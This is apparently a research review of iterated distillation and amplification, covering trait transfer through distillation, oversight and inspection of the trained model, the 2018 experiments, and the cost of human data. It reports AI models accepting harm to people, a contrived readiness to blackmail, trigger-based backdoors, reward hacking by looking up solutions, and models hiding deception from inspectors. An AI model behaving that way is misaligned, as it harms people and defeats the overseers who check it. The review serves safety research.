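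In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained student models on correct answers to ordinary questions, which are much closer to what X would learn from than number sequences are. They made two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its assigned goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which concerned safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Students built on different base models learned from these answers and got better at such questions. The students then faced invented management decisions in which reaching a goal carried a stated risk of hurting someone. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For a student based on IBM's Granite model, the figures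 were 52% and 28%.

The two teachers would have chosen differently on about 2% of the word fragments in the answers, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those fragments out of training cut the gap by 59% for the Granite student but by only 29% for the other student. The effect remained after another model rewrote the answers. The transfer was weaker with a second family of teachers, from Mistral, and the Granite student hardly showed it.

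Reinforcement learning from a teacher's scores may not avoid the problem. In a further test by Tang and Yen, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than those scored by the cautious one, by about 7 points for one student and 9 for the other. The scores measured the probability the teacher assigned to the student's words, not their quality, but they still passed on a disposition without any text from the teacher.

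*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is the closest test for models that copy steps. Its student models learned from records of the actions of AI agents with unsafe tendencies, after a filter had removed the visible signs of those tendencies. The students acquired the tendencies anyway. The remaining actions were, if anything, milder than an ordinary agent's, so a student that copied only the visible choices would have become more cautious.

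Amplification also aims to produce a very large number of training answers, and more data can pass on more of a teacher's unwanted traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an "evil" persona and had it generate filtered data on unrelated topics. AI judges rated 11% of a student's answers unsafe after training on 10,000 examples and 34% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. In related tests on animal preferences, repeating a small set of examples didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. A small pilot run could therefore miss a problem that would appear in the full run.

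Researchers had deliberately altered the teachers in these tests, but something similar turned up in a commercial model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits that Google's Gemini showed after supervised training on example answers. They traced two, confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written the examples. For some small groups of prompts, the traits remained when the examples were removed but disappeared when a different model answered the same prompts. More generally, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

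### What this does to the third premise

Part of this evidence supports the premise, because if a teacher's broad dispositions pass to its students, a trustworthy team should tend to produce a trustworthy X. Tang and Yen's cautious teacher made its students more cautious than before, though also somewhat less willing to take harmless practical steps. Engels and Nanda likewise expect that once a developer has trained one model to behave as wanted, later models can learn to do the same fairly easily from its answers.

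The premise holds less well for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse every request that contained a secret trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused about 1% of them, no more than before. Other students were trained to match the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts without the trigger. They refused up to 85.5% of triggered requests.

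The first of these results is reassuring about hidden flaws in the teacher, because X in the 2018 design learns from written answers. But the same mechanism should apply to rare good behaviour. Suppose H is careful to consult the public before any plan that would demolish homes, and such plans almost never come up in training. X might learn everything else about H's judgment and miss that. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test this kind of caution, but their explanation doesn't depend on whether the rare behaviour is good or bad.

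None of these experiments ran an amplification loop, which, unlike them, uses a teacher partly made of copies of the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits pass much more strongly within one model than between different models, so amplification is the riskier case. But if X keeps training from its own current weights, any trait it picks up from its copies is one it already had, so the loop is more likely to preserve a flaw than to introduce one. New traits could still enter through the human predictor H', which has its own habits and writes the final answer to every question X trains on.

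### Keeping the team on as overseer

Some remedies change the training itself. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also describes a training penalty that suppresses hidden traits while preserving performance on the task, but developers need to know which trait they are looking for. Tang and Yen tried two forms of further safety training after distillation. Supervised training on safety examples made the students avoid harm less often. Training on preferences between answers made them avoid it more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than a student of the unaltered model.

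The reply most specific to iterated amplification is that the team can inspect X as well as supply answers. Ordinary oversight gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the person, but here the overseer is the person plus many copies of the model, which together should be stronger than X alone. Nguyen says this overseer should find out why X gives each answer, to catch cases where X does the right thing for a bad reason, and should search for unusual inputs on which X would behave badly, adding them to training before anyone else finds them.

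Hubinger considers two ways to inspect X. In the first, the team examines X each time the training target changes, using tools that reveal part of the network's internal workings. The overseer is then always at least as strong as any target X was trained to imitate. X could still become stronger than its targets if it finds a more compact way to do what they do, and a model that became deceptive between inspections could try to hide it. In the second, the team's estimate of how likely X is to do something catastrophic becomes part of the training signal, which pushes X away from deception from the start. But X could learn to pass the inspection without becoming any safer, and its internal workings could become harder to read because training favours whatever the inspectors don't notice.

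Both schedules assume that a person with many weaker helpers can understand a single stronger model. Christiano calls the ideal "ascription universality", which means that whenever the overseer disagrees with a sufficiently simpler system, the overseer's belief is the better one. Nguyen notes that the concept is still vague, including about how much simpler the other system must be.

Another difficulty is that the overseer's helpers are copies of X. If X has a trait that its training answers don't reveal, the helpers inspecting it probably have the trait too, and H depends on their reports about material H can't read. Helpers built on a different base model would be less likely to share X's blind spots, but developers would then have to train a second model of similar ability and find reasons to trust it.

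## Experiments with a learned stand-in for the person

The 2018 design already trains a second model to save human work. A training run needs answers to tens of millions of questions, far more than a person could split into subquestions and answer by combining the results. Christiano and colleagues therefore have the person, H, handle a small share of them and train the second model, the human predictor H', to imitate H. The combined system with H' in place of H, written Amplify^H'(X), answers the rest.

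H' has a narrower task than X. It reads the question and any subquestions and answers so far, and predicts what H would write next, either another subquestion or the final answer. Like H, it never sees the whole context, such as the full table of a permutation. It can copy symbols from earlier in the transcript, which helps because H's next question often inserts the last answer into a fixed template.

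### Four processes at once

Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. The system draws a question, H answers it with help from copies of X, and the system stores the transcript.
2. H' trains on the stored transcripts to predict each of H's decisions.
3. The system draws many more questions, H' answers them with help from copies of X, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning.

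Only the first process needs H, but it needs H throughout training, because H' has to predict how H will respond to X's answers, and those answers change as X learns. Early on, X's answers are mostly nonsense, so the transcripts mainly record H's responses to nonsense, such as the question marks H returns for impossible first stops in the shortest-path task. An H' trained only on these transcripts would see few cases of H building on a good suggestion, and might keep returning question marks after X had improved. Training X thus creates a distribution shift for H', so H' needs fresh transcripts as training continues. A human H would have to stay available for the whole run.

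### Five tasks and a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested this loop on five algorithmic problems. They replaced H with a hand-written program and kept the number of calls to it low.

| Task | Question for X | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, given definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
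| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first stop, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings matching a pattern? | Fill in the first star with 0 and with 1, add the two totals | 10,000 |

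Each task has a size, such as the number of elements in the permutation. The size started at 8 and rose to 64, going up whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, not counting question marks because they are easy to predict. Half of the training problems had the largest size reached so far, and the rest were usually smaller. Ordinary supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to learn the tasks in a reasonable time, so the increase isn't part of amplification itself.

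The baseline was supervised learning on true answers, which a program can compute for all five tasks. OpenAI said the goal was to match this baseline with less information, since X never saw true answers except to the simple lookups. Amplification came close on every task and needed at most modestly more training steps.

H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. If that means ten million for each task, it is about 400 times the number of queries H answered for shortest path and 1,700 times the number for expression evaluation. X still trained on many more examples than H provided, which H' and the copies of X generated. Each run had at least 100,000 batches of 50 problems, with 64 or 128 questions per problem by the end. At 64 questions per problem, X trained on 320 million questions, counting repeats. It used each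 question-and-answer pair about ten times, so there were roughly 32 million different pairs. This estimate is rough because early batches were smaller and some runs were longer.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of amplification. Christiano and colleagues tried to limit calls to H but describe no similar effort to limit their use of true answers, which took them no effort to obtain. Their count also leaves out the lookups, which the system answered automatically and correctly. In a real project, a person might have to answer some of the simplest questions too. The researchers also don't define a query, so it could be a single decision or a whole transcript containing several.

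Imitating H seems to take more queries when its recipe is complicated. Union find and shortest path took the most queries, and their full recipes are more complicated than the table shows. When choosing the first stop on a shortest path, H improves a guess instead of dividing the problem into smaller parts. It asks X for a suggestion and then gets a rival, either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbour of the starting point. H checks that both are next to the starting point and, if they are, asks X about distances to decide which to keep.

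### The extra computation

Using fewer queries requires more computation, because the system must produce the answers that X learns from. Each answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to X and to H'. X then trains on each question and answer about ten times before the system discards the pair, so producing an example takes about as much computation as learning from it, and the total per question is roughly double that of supervised learning. The researchers produced examples in parallel on a separate machine, so training took no longer.

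The doubling depends on reusing the examples. If an answer takes c rounds of calls, each about as expensive as one training step, and X trains on each pair r times, the cost relative to supervised learning is

1 + c/r

With c = 10 and r = 10 this gives 2, compared with 11 without reuse. A drawback of reuse is that pairs kept in the dataset for a long time contain answers from an older, weaker X.

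For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy by how many levels of splitting a question needs. Squares and cubes need only lookups, so Amplify^H'(X) soon gets nearly all of them right, and X learns them from it. Powers from 4 to 7 follow, and so on up to powers from 32 to 63. At each level, X stays less accurate than Amplify^H'(X), and this gap adds to the small loss of accuracy from one level to the next. Accuracy also drops each time the problems get bigger, then recovers.

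### Is splitting cheaper to learn than solving?

Christiano and colleagues expect the saving to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a task with X's help is "strictly easier" than solving it without help. Helpers can't make H's job harder, since an H who can solve a task alone can ignore them and just answer. But an easier job doesn't always take fewer examples to learn. A city planner may find it easy to say which risks of a tram line matter most, yet follow no pattern that a model could learn from 20,000 transcripts.

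In permutation powering, H' only has to learn how to halve 62 different powers and can copy everything else, so 7,000 queries give it more than a hundred examples per power. X, by contrast, has to handle any permutation of up to 64 numbers.

The gap can be much larger in theory. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a task in which a model must determine whether the number of 1s in half the positions of a string of d binary digits is odd or even, without being given those positions. Neural networks can't learn this efficiently from final answers alone. If the training examples also give the result for each pair of relevant positions, then for each group of four, and so on, a simple network can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with d. Wies and colleagues extended the result to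 every function computable in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, these include functions that no efficient method trained only on final answers can predict even slightly better than by guessing.

This supports the value of splitting, but the network in the proof writes out its intermediate results before it answers, while X has to answer in one step. X also trains on the smaller questions, so the theorem doesn't rule out success. But even if the splits are easy to learn, X may not be able to learn the task. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give multiplication as an example. Splitting a long multiplication into short ones is easy, but a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even when trained on correct answers.

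In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how many training examples can be saved by splitting a task, using a model with about 12,000 parameters. The task was to find the last digit of a·b + c·d, where each letter is a single digit. A run succeeded if it reached at least 70% accuracy on new questions. One model trained on 160 examples of the whole task failed in all ten runs. Two specialist models, one for multiplying and one for adding, trained on 160 examples in total and together succeeded in all ten runs, with an average accuracy of 89%. Under a less favourable training setting, they succeeded in four. The single model needed roughly 800 to 2,000 examples to succeed in even a few runs out of ten.

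This happened because the examples covered a much larger share of the smaller questions. There are 10,000 possible full questions, so 160 examples cover 1.6% of them, while 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 possible multiplications. Ootani also trained a single model to write out the intermediate results for the same 160 full questions, and it failed every time, so the extra labels alone weren't enough. But Ootani fixed the way of splitting in advance, so the experiment measures how much data models need to learn the parts, not how much they need to learn to split questions.

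*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two skills on language tasks. The teacher was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the student was Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model. The researchers trained one copy of the student to imitate the teacher's subquestions and another to imitate its answers.

| Who splits | Who answers | School maths problems | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
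| Teacher | Teacher | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Trained student | Teacher | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| Teacher | Trained student | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The student could take over the splitting, but not the answering, with almost no loss in performance. Splitting also transferred better from maths problems to passage questions. In a variant that used the correct answers during training, a student trained to split maths problems scored 51.1 on the passage questions when the teacher did the answering, while a student trained to answer maths problems scored 8.0 when the teacher did the splitting. Wu and colleagues suggest that answering takes a lot of knowledge, which a small model can't learn from a few demonstrations, while splitting relies on general strategies.

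This is the best support for the inference outside toy problems, but it has gaps. Before any training, the student's own splits led to a score of 62.9 on the maths problems, so it already had most of the skill. All the subquestions came before any answers, whereas H' must react to X's answers. The teacher was also a model, and people may split questions less consistently.

A capable language model may need very few demonstrations when the pattern is regular. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a pretrained model solved SCAN, a test of translating artificial commands into sequences of actions, from 8 examples of splitting a command and 14 of translating the pieces. Earlier models, trained on most of a set of over 20,000 examples, did poorly when the test commands needed longer action sequences. However, the 14 translation examples covered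 every kind of expression in SCAN, and nobody could write such a list for transit planning.

Christiano and colleagues warned that realistic tasks would take far more queries than their toy tasks, and that imitating H might require a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models, so H' wouldn't have to learn language from H's transcripts. No one yet knows how many transcripts it would need to learn one person's judgment on a difficult subject.

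### When several splits would work

The program that stood in for H followed one recipe per task, but people have more choice in how they split a question. For *Break It Down* (2020), a collection of split questions, 64 crowd workers qualified by correctly splitting at least eight of ten practice questions. They saw the question but not the picture or text it was about, much as H works without the full context. *MoNaCo* (2025) is a smaller collection of harder questions, which four experienced workers split. *MoNaCo* notes that one question can have several valid splits, some finer than others. An H' trained on several people's work would have to choose between their styles or mix them.

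Imitating a split closely doesn't guarantee a useful one. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose the next intermediate result between an input and the desired output, and another to write the line of code that produces it. In one example, the input was [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and the right next step was to subtract 2 from each number, giving [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A model trained by imitation proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, but no available operation produces this list because it would have to turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

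The researchers compared a model trained only to imitate with one that was also rewarded for proposals the code-writing model could use. On one set of list problems, the imitator matched the recorded step 79% of the time and the rewarded model only 32%. But the imitator's steps led to correct solutions for 66.5% of the problems, and the rewarded model's for 73.6%. The recorded steps led to correct solutions for 94.7%, so imperfect copying lowered the imitator's solution rate by 28 percentage points. On string problems, where the order of the steps is fixed, both methods reached 94.1%. The 2018 tasks, with one recipe each, are closer to the string problems, so they were unlikely to reveal this weakness of imitation.

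Training H' for usefulness would be harder in iterated amplification. Zenkner and colleagues computed their reward from a known correct program, but amplification is meant for questions without known answers. They also held the code-writing model fixed. The model that proposes steps needs retraining whenever the code-writing model changes, and in amplification X changes constantly. When H's choice of subquestions defines what a good answer is, rewarding H' for subquestions that X finds easy could also teach H' to stop asking about shops along the tram route only because X answers such questions badly.

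People can show how useful a decomposition is by doing the work themselves. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), a model learned how to split faulty programs so that people could repair them, using records of other people's repairs. The splits made little difference on problems that took non-experts under 25 minutes, but helped considerably on those that took over 40 minutes.

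### What the toy tasks supplied

In the 2018 experiments, a program split the tasks instead of a person. OpenAI said that using real people would introduce complications and planned to do so later. The program never got tired or answered the same question differently on two days, and the researchers already knew that its methods for splitting tasks worked. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier splits people would produce. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful splits, and expect that researchers would have to find better methods and train experts to use them.

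In July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 paper as the only one to have implemented the method. They noted that it trained a new model for each task, and that most of its questions split into smaller questions of the same kind. A model for transit planning, by contrast, would have to handle cost estimates, passenger forecasts and legal questions together. The experiments also left out the learned rewards that Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use.

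The researchers chose the training questions to suit the recipes, giving each of five ranges of powers (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) an equal share, so X was trained on plenty of examples of every subquestion H might ask. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, just over half the questions would have been about powers of 32 or more and only 3% about squares and cubes, on which everything else depends. They could balance the questions this way because they could list the subquestions in advance. Developers working on a real task would have no such list, and Ootani's results suggest that a model can fail completely on questions when too few of its training examples cover them.

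## What human steps cost and how much data a budget buys

The program that stood in for H in 2018 was free to run, but people charge for their time. If a developer has a budget B, a person costs c per node, and people handle n nodes for each finished training example, the number of examples is

N = B / (c × n)

At each node, a person splits a question and combines the answers or, at a leaf, answers the question directly. As a made-up example, suppose each node costs $5, every question above the leaves splits into four, the splitting goes three levels deep, and the budget is $1 million. Each tree then has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes and costs $425, so the budget covers 2,352 complete trees.

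| Who handles the nodes | Cost of human work | Examples for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| People handle all 85 | $425 per example | about 2,350 |
| People handle the top node, X answers the four subquestions | $5 per example | 200,000 |
| People handle 20,000 nodes to train H', which then takes over | $100,000 in total | depends on computation and the accuracy of H' |

The jump from 2,350 to 200,000 examples overstates the advantage of amplification, because people also had to help make the easier examples that taught X to answer the subquestions. If the developer spreads the million dollars evenly over the four levels of the tree, each level gets 50,000 examples. People who work through whole trees also produce 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, but three quarters are leaves and only 2,350 are questions of full difficulty. Amplification therefore produces about 21 times as many full-difficulty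 examples for the same money.

People don't have to handle every top node. Hubinger notes that the model can take the person's place in a fixed share of cases, or mostly when it is confident. If people handle one top node in twenty, n is 0.05, the human cost per example falls to 25 cents, and the budget covers four million examples.

Once H' replaces the human workers, $900,000 remains for computation. At a hypothetical cost of one cent per example, that would produce 90 million examples, but their quality depends on H'. If H' gets 99% of nodes right, and one wrong node anywhere in the tree spoils the result, only 43% of the top answers are correct. More computation would produce more answers of the same quality. To improve H', the developer probably has to buy more human work, and if H' needs more than 200,000 nodes to become usable, the $1 million budget is too small.

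The shortest-path task in the 2018 experiments used 24,000 queries. At $5 each, those queries would have cost $120,000, while ten million solved examples from an expert would have cost $50 million at the same price. Christiano and colleagues call the cost of tens of millions of expert examples prohibitive.

### Judgments that go out of date

Developers could spend much less if they collected human work once and reused it for every later model. This is possible in image classification, since a picture of a cat keeps its label whichever model is learning from it. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explains why many other kinds of training can't reuse human work this way.

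His example is a system that answers questions. People could write a database of questions with good answers, and any number of models could train on it. But this training treats every answer that differs from the stored one as equally wrong, and it pushes the model to answer the way a person would. The model wouldn't learn to admit that it doesn't know a common-sense fact, because the people who wrote the answers knew it. It also wouldn't learn to give a stiff, formulaic reply when that is the clearest it can manage.

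If people instead score the answers the model gives, the model can find its own way of answering well. But those scores apply only to those answers. A different model gives different answers, and so does the same model after more training, so people have to keep scoring.

A model that interacts with the world also changes the situations it encounters. Christiano points out that users may respond to a chatbot's mistakes by explaining very explicitly what kind of mistake it is making. People rarely talk to each other like that, so a database of human conversations would contain few examples of it.

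Only part of a transcript from iterated amplification would stay useful for the next model. H chooses the first subquestion before X has answered anything, so that choice doesn't depend on which model is in training. With four subquestions per node, the other four decisions (three more subquestions and the final answer) respond to something X wrote. If a new X makes new kinds of mistakes, H' needs training examples of how H deals with them. Even the first subquestion may go out of date, because H could ask a stronger X a bigger question. The developer might therefore have to pay much of the $100,000 for H' again with each new model.

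Christiano gave the example of training models to explain their own behaviour, where very little would carry over. The number of possible explanations is enormous, the right kind may depend on the model being explained, and machine explanations may look quite different from human ones. He knew of no work that used supervised learning for this, and thought the cost of human feedback was a main reason. He suggested several ways to economise, including what is now called a reward model, but thought this would be hard to do well.

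### What an expert's node costs

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers. At those rates, $5 buys 45 seconds of an attorney's time or two and a half minutes of an engineer's.

H needs much longer than that on a realistic task, because H has to read the question, perhaps some of the material behind it, and every answer X returns. Workers who write training data already spend hours on each item. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these workers, follows Katya, a writer who took a job with Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. For each task, she invented a question, wrote an ideal answer and listed in detail what makes an answer ideal. This took several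 hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

The developer also pays the company that finds the experts. Mercor, one such company, passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents obtained by The Information. Its customers therefore pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar an expert earns.

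Some of the work turns out to be unusable. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a post on a personal blog, recommends comparing suppliers by the cost of each accepted piece of work, since a low hourly rate can hide a lot of rework and argument over what counts as correct. Including all this, the cost of a node is

c = m × (w × t + r) / a

where w is the hourly wage, t the time in hours, r the reviewer's pay, m the recruiting company's markup and a the share of the work that passes review. Suppose an attorney at $400 an hour spends 15 minutes on a node, a second attorney checks it in five, and 80% of nodes pass. With a markup of 1.5, each accepted node costs $250. The times and the pass rate are guesses, but the wage and the markup come from the current market.

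At $250 a node, a whole tree costs $21,250, and the million-dollar budget pays for 47 trees. If people handle only the top node, the budget pays for 4,000 examples. The 20,000 nodes for H' cost $5 million, five times the budget.

Settling disagreements by majority vote among three people triples the price of each node, and the majority can still be wrong, as Shi, Christ and colleagues found with their committees of three. A vote also makes little sense when people disagree about values, as they might over the tram and the buses, because there is no mistake for the majority to correct. Somebody has to decide whose judgment H' should learn, and may have to discard the rest.

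Checking that people did the work themselves is also hard. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people who build and buy training tasks, and one of them asked how anyone could make sure that contractors weren't just using language models. This would be especially damaging in iterated amplification. If H secretly pastes each question into a chatbot, H' learns to imitate the chatbot, and the developer pays an expert's wage for a model's judgment.

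People also have to be available throughout training, because training H' continually requires fresh transcripts. At 20 minutes a node including review, 20,000 nodes take about 6,700 hours. If training lasts eight weeks, that is full-time work for 21 attorneys, before any rework. The contractor market offers little continuity. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined it and was cancelled a few days later, ending the work of several hundred people. A developer who wants H' to learn one consistent way of splitting questions would need to keep the same experts for much longer.

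### How much developers already spend

Large developers could afford $5 million. Lora Kelley reports in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The experts' share of the $5 million, about $3.3 million, is less than one day of those payments.

Spending on human data has grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, according to 茄子. Sacra's market-research profile, *Mercor*, estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. These are gross figures, so they include what Mercor pays contractors. Its competitor Handshake has AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor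 Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Computation still costs much more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. About half a percent of that sum, $100 million, would buy enough of H's transcripts for 400,000 expert nodes. Nobody knows whether 400,000 would be enough for a task like transit planning. If H' needed ten million, they would cost $2.5 billion, a significant expense even for the largest developers.

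Much of the money goes to work that a developer can use repeatedly. Developers increasingly train models in reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces such as a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program. Each environment comes with tasks and a grader that scores the model's attempts, usually automatically. A grader can be a software test, or a language model that compares the result with a list of criteria written by people like Katya. Barber and Denain collected these prices around the turn of 2026:

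| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes the website copies as one-time purchases and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. The grader works on any model's attempts, so a developer can use the same task in several training runs. But a model learns little from a task it almost always solves, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

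Suppose a task costs $1,000 in human work and a model attempts it 128 times. Each scored attempt costs less than $8 in human work, and less still if another model uses the task later. If an attorney spent 15 minutes reading each attempt, the wages alone would come to $12,800, and someone would have to read the next model's attempts too.

Cheap tasks can cost more than they save. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computation, so a bad $200 task could waste twelve times its price. Careless human transcripts can waste money in the same way, because H' repeats the habits it learned from them across millions of answers that the developer pays to generate and then to train on. Better human work at the start could therefore be worth a high price per node.

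### When the safer signal costs more

The price of human work affects safety because developers choose between training signals. Suppose one developer spends $1 million on 4,000 examples in which an attorney handled the top node. Another spends the same amount on 1,000 environment tasks and gets 128,000 automatically scored attempts. The second model has 32 times as much training data and may well sell better. If the automatic graders miss something important, the second developer may find out late or never, and the first has little reason to keep paying for attorneys.

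The graders miss some cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently named this as a top concern. A model might look up the solution, or find it in later versions of the code it is supposed to repair. Builders go through many rounds of revision to close such gaps, which can work for software but not for a transit plan whose flaws nobody can spot.

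Several researchers have therefore made low cost a requirement for safety methods. Leike and colleagues want aligned agents to cost no more to train and perform no worse than unaligned ones, so that developers have no incentive to build unaligned ones. Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* sets a similar requirement, known as competitiveness. If a method is uncompetitive, it isn't enough for one developer to adopt it, because others will go ahead without it, and avoiding trouble would take global coordination. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano describes the long-term goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned version that works nearly as well.

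*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date competitiveness. A system that does excellent work could still lose because it was too expensive or arrived too late. Hubinger uses two categories. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. This second standard allows some extra expense or delay, since a team that is a year ahead might accept a delay of three months.

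Hubinger thinks iterated amplification could be competitive to train for tasks that mainly involve thinking, such as general decision-making, because imitating human language may give a model a rich signal to learn from. He is less hopeful about skills like fine motor control. He also thinks inspecting models for deception could add to the cost. If training doesn't produce models that the inspectors can understand, models may rarely pass, and a developer could pay for all the human work and still have no model to release.

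Expensive human feedback puts methods that rely on it heavily at a disadvantage against methods that need less. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano says that more interaction with people tends to be better for keeping AI under control, and that several of the approaches he sees depend on it heavily. He adds that, more immediately, the expense was already holding up research on these approaches. An academic group, for example, can't spend $5 million to find out whether H' works on legal questions.

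The argument depends on developers responding mainly to cost, which current spending only partly supports. Developers buy expensive human work in enormous quantities when it makes their models better. But much of that work goes into writing tasks, example answers and grading criteria, after which the model can train without human supervision. Their willingness to pay for this is weak evidence that they would pay people to take part throughout training when a cheaper signal gives a product that sells as well. For a large developer, recruiting, training and checking a stable group of experts may also be harder than paying them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality was.

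### More data or better data

Early accounts of the method paid little attention to this problem. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra expects the finished model to cost about as much to run as any other, because it is just another model, trained in an unusual way. She calls the cost of training it "a more open question" and says she hadn't explored what would have to be true for training to be affordable.

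A reader later asked on a forum why both her summary and the 2018 paper put so little emphasis on training efficiency. The reader had understood amplification mainly as a way to get more data, in the form of many answers that the original human hadn't given. Another participant replied that the data also had to be better. A person working with several copies of the model should write better speeches or play better chess than the model alone, because the team's answers approximate what the model would produce if it thought for longer.

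Having X, the model being trained, answer the subquestions reduces the human work needed for each hard example. It also gives X answers better than its own to learn from. Using H', a model that imitates the human H, only increases the number of examples, because H' can at best split questions as well as H does. A developer with unlimited human time could drop H' without losing anything, but would still need amplification to get past what one person can do.

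The second participant pointed out that Christiano had discussed competitiveness in several posts, and guessed that he would call the method plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. The extra human effort could be a small fraction of the total cost if a model could learn well from rewards that people had given in only some cases. The participant found it very hard to predict how the method would compare with completely different systems, such as language models like GPT-2. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano says he was looking for aligned versions of two kinds of reinforcement learning and wasn't trying to compete with other kinds of AI for the time being.

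Another commenter found it implausible that amplification with a safe form of distillation could keep up with the strongest systems of its time, because other developers would not restrict their training this way. The 2018 results don't resolve this objection, because they compare amplification with supervised learning on correct answers, while a competitor would train on easily measured proxies.

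### Data shortages and the pace of AI

The high cost of human data might slow all AI developers, which would at least give careful ones more time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines how much data shortages would matter if AI systems took over AI research and improved their own software faster and faster, without needing much more hardware. It concludes that shortages would slow this process but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

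Developers now improve their training data by collecting better human work, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models step by step. Forethought argues that this works only until the data reaches a "human-quality ceiling", where it is about as good as the best experts can make it. After that, AI systems would have to produce better demonstrations themselves by thinking for a long time about each one, which Forethought identifies as the core idea of iterated distillation and amplification. Progress slows at the ceiling because this method costs more than recording an expert.

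Models will also need new training data when AI systems invent new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of human-written explanations and programs. No such material would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. A single write-up wouldn't be enough, since models still need far more examples than people do. The AI systems would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, and training on purely synthetic data often works less well than including some human data.

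Forethought argues that these costs apply about equally at every stage, so they lengthen each step without changing the trend. If successive improvements would have taken 8, 4 and 2 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought's article says it would be surprising if the data problems more than doubled the total time. Data quality is already close to its limit in many areas, and if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

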